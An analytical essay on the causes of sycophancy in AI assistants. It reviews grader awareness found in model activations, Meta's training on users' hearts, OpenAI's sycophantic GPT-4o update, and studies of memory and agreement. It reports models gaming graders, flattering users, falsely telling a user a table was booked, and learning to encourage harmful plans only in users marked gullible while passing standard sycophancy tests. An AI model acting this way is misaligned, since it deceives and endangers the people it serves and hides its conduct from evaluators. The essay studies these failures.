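A mention of reward in a model's reasoning doesn't establish its motive either. Turner lists four things that a line such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" could mean. The model may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating the way people write about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward in itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that o3's reasoning did not directly reveal why it misbehaved. The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*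 questions whether the published transcripts show what OpenAI says they do.

When a model's reasoning doesn't mention graders, its motives are just as hard to interpret. In a test where o3 could falsify safety logs, reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% of cases at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing the old ones down. Some models can also leave things out of their reasoning when asked. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 did so 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

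The most relevant evidence therefore comes from activations. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a search for thoughts about graders that the model didn't write down during coding training. The researchers used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, and checked its results with simpler detectors because its descriptions are sometimes false. They found that the model often represented the existence of a grader without mentioning it. Usually this looked like a passive belief, but in some cases the model seemed to choose actions to satisfy the grader. Both became more common as training went on, mainly in tasks where another AI judged the model's conduct or style.

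The researchers then subtracted the directions associated with graders from the model's activations. The model less often flagged small decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. Its scores also fell, though its solutions to the coding problems seemed to change little. Like stock praise, these mannerisms make an answer more agreeable to a judge without improving the work, and their frequency depended at least partly on the model representing a judge.

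Habit still seems to explain some of the mannerisms. When the researchers rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, the mannerisms became less common, but the model's awareness of a grader fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have been triggering the mannerisms. The researchers found little awareness of a grader in transcripts from real use inside the company, so any mannerisms that appear there probably have another source. Anthropic ran these tests only on coding tasks, and on a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released.

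Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with compliments. A researcher with access to an assistant's activations could find the directions for "a grader will score this answer" and "this user wants approval", subtract each during ordinary chats, and count how often the model still writes "Great question". If the model still wrote the phrase after both subtractions, and its other behaviour showed that the subtractions had worked, the praise would look much more like a habit than an attempt to win approval.

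## Whose approval was rewarded: raters, users or usage figures

Raters, users and usage figures can give different signals about the same answer. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother. A paid rater compares two answers to this stranger's question. The user reads one answer about their own brother and might click thumbs up or thumbs down. A usage figure records only that the same account opened the app again on Thursday. An answer that takes the user's side could delight the user and leave the rater indifferent, and the user might have come back on Thursday for an unrelated reason, such as looking for a recipe.

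Outsiders often misjudge what satisfied the user. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' ratings of their own conversations with ratings from outside annotators. When most annotators gave one grade and a single annotator gave another, the user's rating matched the single annotator's in about 37% of conversations.

Users' approval can also be a poor guide to what helped them. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first assistant, but an AI grader's quality scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between that assistant and the others.

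### What users' clicks reward

Users of Meta's AI app can press and hold an answer to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. The researchers used it alongside scores for helpfulness and safety to train versions of Meta's Llama model, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

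| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, so the assistant lost some of the raters' approval when it was trained harder to earn users' hearts. The two scores were generally positively correlated, so the drop doesn't show that users and raters want opposite things. Han and colleagues think helpfulness fell because training for hearts left less room to improve it.

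The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts from users increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the highest weight also started writing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye.

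Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which a company that wanted longer conversations would not have chosen.

The link between hearts and return visits is also weak. Han and colleagues found that an increase of ten percentage points in the share of answers a person hearted on their first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But only about one answer in a thousand receives a heart, so a 28% rise in hearts is an increase of 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. The true effect of a friendlier tone could be larger, because many people may like an answer without clicking anything.

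### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the model was flattering users far too much. It changed the model's system prompt late that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

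A new signal can do this without anyone touching the old one, because what matters is their relative weight:

total reward = weight of old signal × old score + weight of new signal × new score

Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the old signal and 0.5 higher on users' clicks. If the old signal has a weight of 0.7 and clicks have a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores 0.06 higher overall. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so training starts to favor it. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but this example shows how a modest change could reverse which answer training favors.

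According to OpenAI, the older signal was restraining the flattery, which makes it harder to blame this episode on paid raters. But raters can't be ruled out as a cause, because OpenAI didn't say whether that signal came from them, AI judges or something else.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. It then tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. These tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and the results were positive. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite this because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block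 a release.

### Clicks or return visits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, and report details that OpenAI's accounts leave out. They say engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on users. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

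The claim about return visits comes from unnamed sources, but it fits what OpenAI has said publicly. The company acknowledges that its A/B tests include usage patterns, though it doesn't say which ones. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had tracked how often people used the product since early 2023. A spokesperson said the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

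OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the Times's version makes the decision look less like an oversight.

The case for blaming users' clicks is that they changed what the model learned. OpenAI used return visits only to choose between finished candidates, so they couldn't make any of them more flattering. The Times also reports that when OpenAI's teams examined HH, they concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. On this reading, the episode was reward hacking of the kind Han and colleagues saw at Meta, except that the signal was thumbs ratings instead of heart reactions.

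People who blame engagement can answer that a flattering candidate model harms nobody until a company releases it. OpenAI had other candidates and a warning from its own specialists, and it chose HH, the version that brought people back. According to the Times, HH also did too much to keep conversations going, whereas the Meta models trained on heart reactions tended to steer conversations toward an end. That difference is some evidence for their view, but people may give thumbs for different reasons than they give hearts, and OpenAI hasn't published what its reward based on thumbs ratings favoured.

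The version OpenAI restored complicates both explanations. It dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had been too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain flattery in March. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It therefore tolerated a flattering model for a while, though the reported reason was preserving those abilities rather than keeping users engaged.

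It seems most plausible that clicks made HH more flattering and that OpenAI released it because of user metrics, including return visits. It is unclear whether return visits made the difference, because users also preferred HH. A case where users preferred one version but returned more often to another would help settle this. Neither account suggests that OpenAI put return visits into the training reward itself. All of this is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimise for time spent.

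At least one company has trained its chatbots for engagement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper in which Chai Research, which makes companion chatbots, described doing this. However, the maker of a companion app has stronger reasons to train for engagement than the maker of a coding assistant.

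OpenAI's later conduct is mixed evidence. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was under pressure to win people back, but the reported memo doesn't show that anyone proposed using flattery to do it.

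In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". The effect on flattery depends a lot on how the company measures this. Flattery should do worse if the company asks people a month later whether the advice they got turned out well. But if it counts who is still using the app then, it will be rewarding engagement instead of clicks.

### Training on users who can be misled

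Users' approval may also teach a model to treat people differently. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated, then ran another round.

In one conversation, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay clean after an overdose asked whether to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit. After training, the model called it a great idea. In another, a restaurant's booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model told the user it had reserved the table. Training had discouraged it from admitting the error because users gave worse ratings when it did.

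At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. They also gave the model notes about each person, including traits such as "gullible" or "independent". The model learned to encourage the susceptible users' harmful wishes while giving the others sensible advice.

Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that endorsing a harmful plan gains 0.5 points with them and loses 0.8 with everyone else. Endorsing harmful plans for all users would change the average reward by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about −0.77. Endorsing them only for susceptible users would change it by +0.01. Training would favour this selective behaviour because, although the gain is tiny, nothing in the reward counteracts it.

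Stock praise, by contrast, can raise average approval even if some users dislike it. If "Great question" raises approval by 0.02 points for nine users in ten and lowers it by 0.05 for the tenth, saying it to everyone raises the average by 0.013. A model trained on users' clicks could therefore flatter everyone in small ways and limit dangerous agreement to a few users.

Paid raters are harder to exploit like this. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will score its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. Williams and colleagues therefore predict that models trained on user feedback will adapt their manipulation to the individual, and that ordinary tests will miss it. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on two standard sycophancy tests were no different after training.

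Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about reservations and began to talk people out of making them. When one user asked whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring, the model said it could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a weekend pass.

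The researchers wrote the instructions for how the simulated users should react, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback but not how often real people give it. The known cases with real users look cruder. GPT-4o flattered people indiscriminately, and users noticed within days. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". Meta's model said goodbye to people regardless of what they had typed.

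The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases don't show that the model picked out vulnerable people, because a model that validates everyone would also do the most harm to those least able to resist it.

### When the person who asked also gives the rating

Shapira and colleagues make a more precise prediction about users and raters, which they call the author-coupling conjecture. A rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if the rater thinks the user is wrong, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that rater always holds the user's belief.

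Suppose one person in five believes a myth. Believers choose an answer that agrees with the myth in 75% of comparisons, and non-believers choose it in 45%. Independent raters will then choose the agreeing answer in 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 45% = 51% of comparisons, while authors who believe the myth will choose it in 75%. If the model agreed with the myth 40% of the time before training, the reweighting formula with β = 1 gives 41% after training on the independent raters' choices and 67% after training on these authors' choices.

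No published study appears to have tested the conjecture directly. An experiment could ask people to write questions that reveal what they believe, including some common mistakes, and then produce two answers to each question, one agreeing and one correcting, with similar length and tone. Three people would judge each pair:

| Person judging the answers | Holds the mistaken belief | Is the person being answered |
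|---|---|---|
| The author | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger who believes the same thing | Yes | No |
| A stranger who knows better | No | No |

If the author and the like-minded stranger choose the agreeing answer equally often, shared belief explains the effect. If the author chooses it more often, people also like an assistant to agree with them personally. The researchers would then train one reward model on authors' choices and another on strangers' choices, use each to train an assistant, and compare how often the two assistants endorse false claims.

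The same design could test stock praise by adding "Great question" to one of two otherwise identical answers. The phrase involves no belief that raters might share, so any difference between authors and strangers would come from being the one complimented. This version seems the most useful for explaining the phrases people complain about, and it would be cheap to run.

The closest evidence comes from the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. Voters in Chatbot Arena are users of an open platform, while HH-RLHF's crowd-workers chose answers as if they had written the requests. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 7.8 points when little was at stake and by 16.3 points when much was at stake. Among the crowd-workers, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. We would expect this difference if people want support most when the problem is their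 own.

The comparison is a weak test, though. The two datasets differ in their questions, models and instructions, and across all claims the crowd-workers favoured agreement slightly more than the Arena voters did. HH-RLHF may not be a good example of independent rating, because Williams and colleagues note that annotators in the work behind it sometimes talked to the model themselves.

If the conjecture is right, a company can get the effect without collecting its own users' clicks. Ryan Greenblatt believes that companies have trained much harder for Chatbot Arena rankings since 2024. That would mean training for the approval of people who judge answers to their own questions, whether or not they come back.

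### Memory and agreement

Assistants increasingly keep notes about their users, which gives a model more to adapt to. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues from MIT and Penn State tested how this affects agreement. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each.

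The researchers then rewrote ten Reddit posts, whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, as problems any student might have. Five models gave advice on each problem, given either no background, a student's real conversations, or a short profile drawn from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change after the student's conversations | Change with a profile |
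|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Other results from the study make it less likely that a model agrees more because it can tailor its answers to please a particular user, even though the large effects of profiles seem to suggest this. The students rated how well two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, had inferred their personalities, and better inferences didn't go with more agreement. Conversations about facts and writing tasks that had nothing to do with the student also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe's MIT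 article about the study, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the raw conversations didn't. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have influenced the models more than the information did. A model told to tailor its advice may respond as if it had been asked to be supportive.

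Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 models. Placing a matching profile directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person raised it too, but long analytical text lowered it slightly. This fits the idea that models become more agreeable when the surrounding text is personal, whoever the person is.

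In the MIT study, the model's political explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when it had inferred those views accurately. Even that could have been a way of making the explanations relevant to the student, as when a teacher chooses examples the class will recognise.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is similarly inconclusive, since the company saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general increase. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that a model can use background information without becoming more agreeable, at least on these ten problems. However, the MIT researchers built their own profiles, and memory in commercial products may work differently.

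A better test would vary how the user seems to feel about criticism. One profile could describe someone who thanked a friend for telling them a harsh truth, and another someone who stopped speaking to a friend for doing so. The profiles should be equally long and personal and contain no instructions. Suppose a model sides with 40% of users when it has no profile. If the figure rises to 60% with both profiles, personal context is making the model more agreeable. If it rises to 60% for the person who hates criticism and falls to 25% for the one who values it, the model is adapting to what each user would approve of.

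That still wouldn't show whether the model had learned to do this from raters or from users. A company could find out by training one copy of a model on raters' choices and another on its users' clicks, then giving both copies the same pair of profiles. Raters normally score answers without knowing anything about the user, so their choices give a model little reason to treat the two people differently. If only the copy trained on clicks learned to treat them differently, users' approval would be the likely cause.
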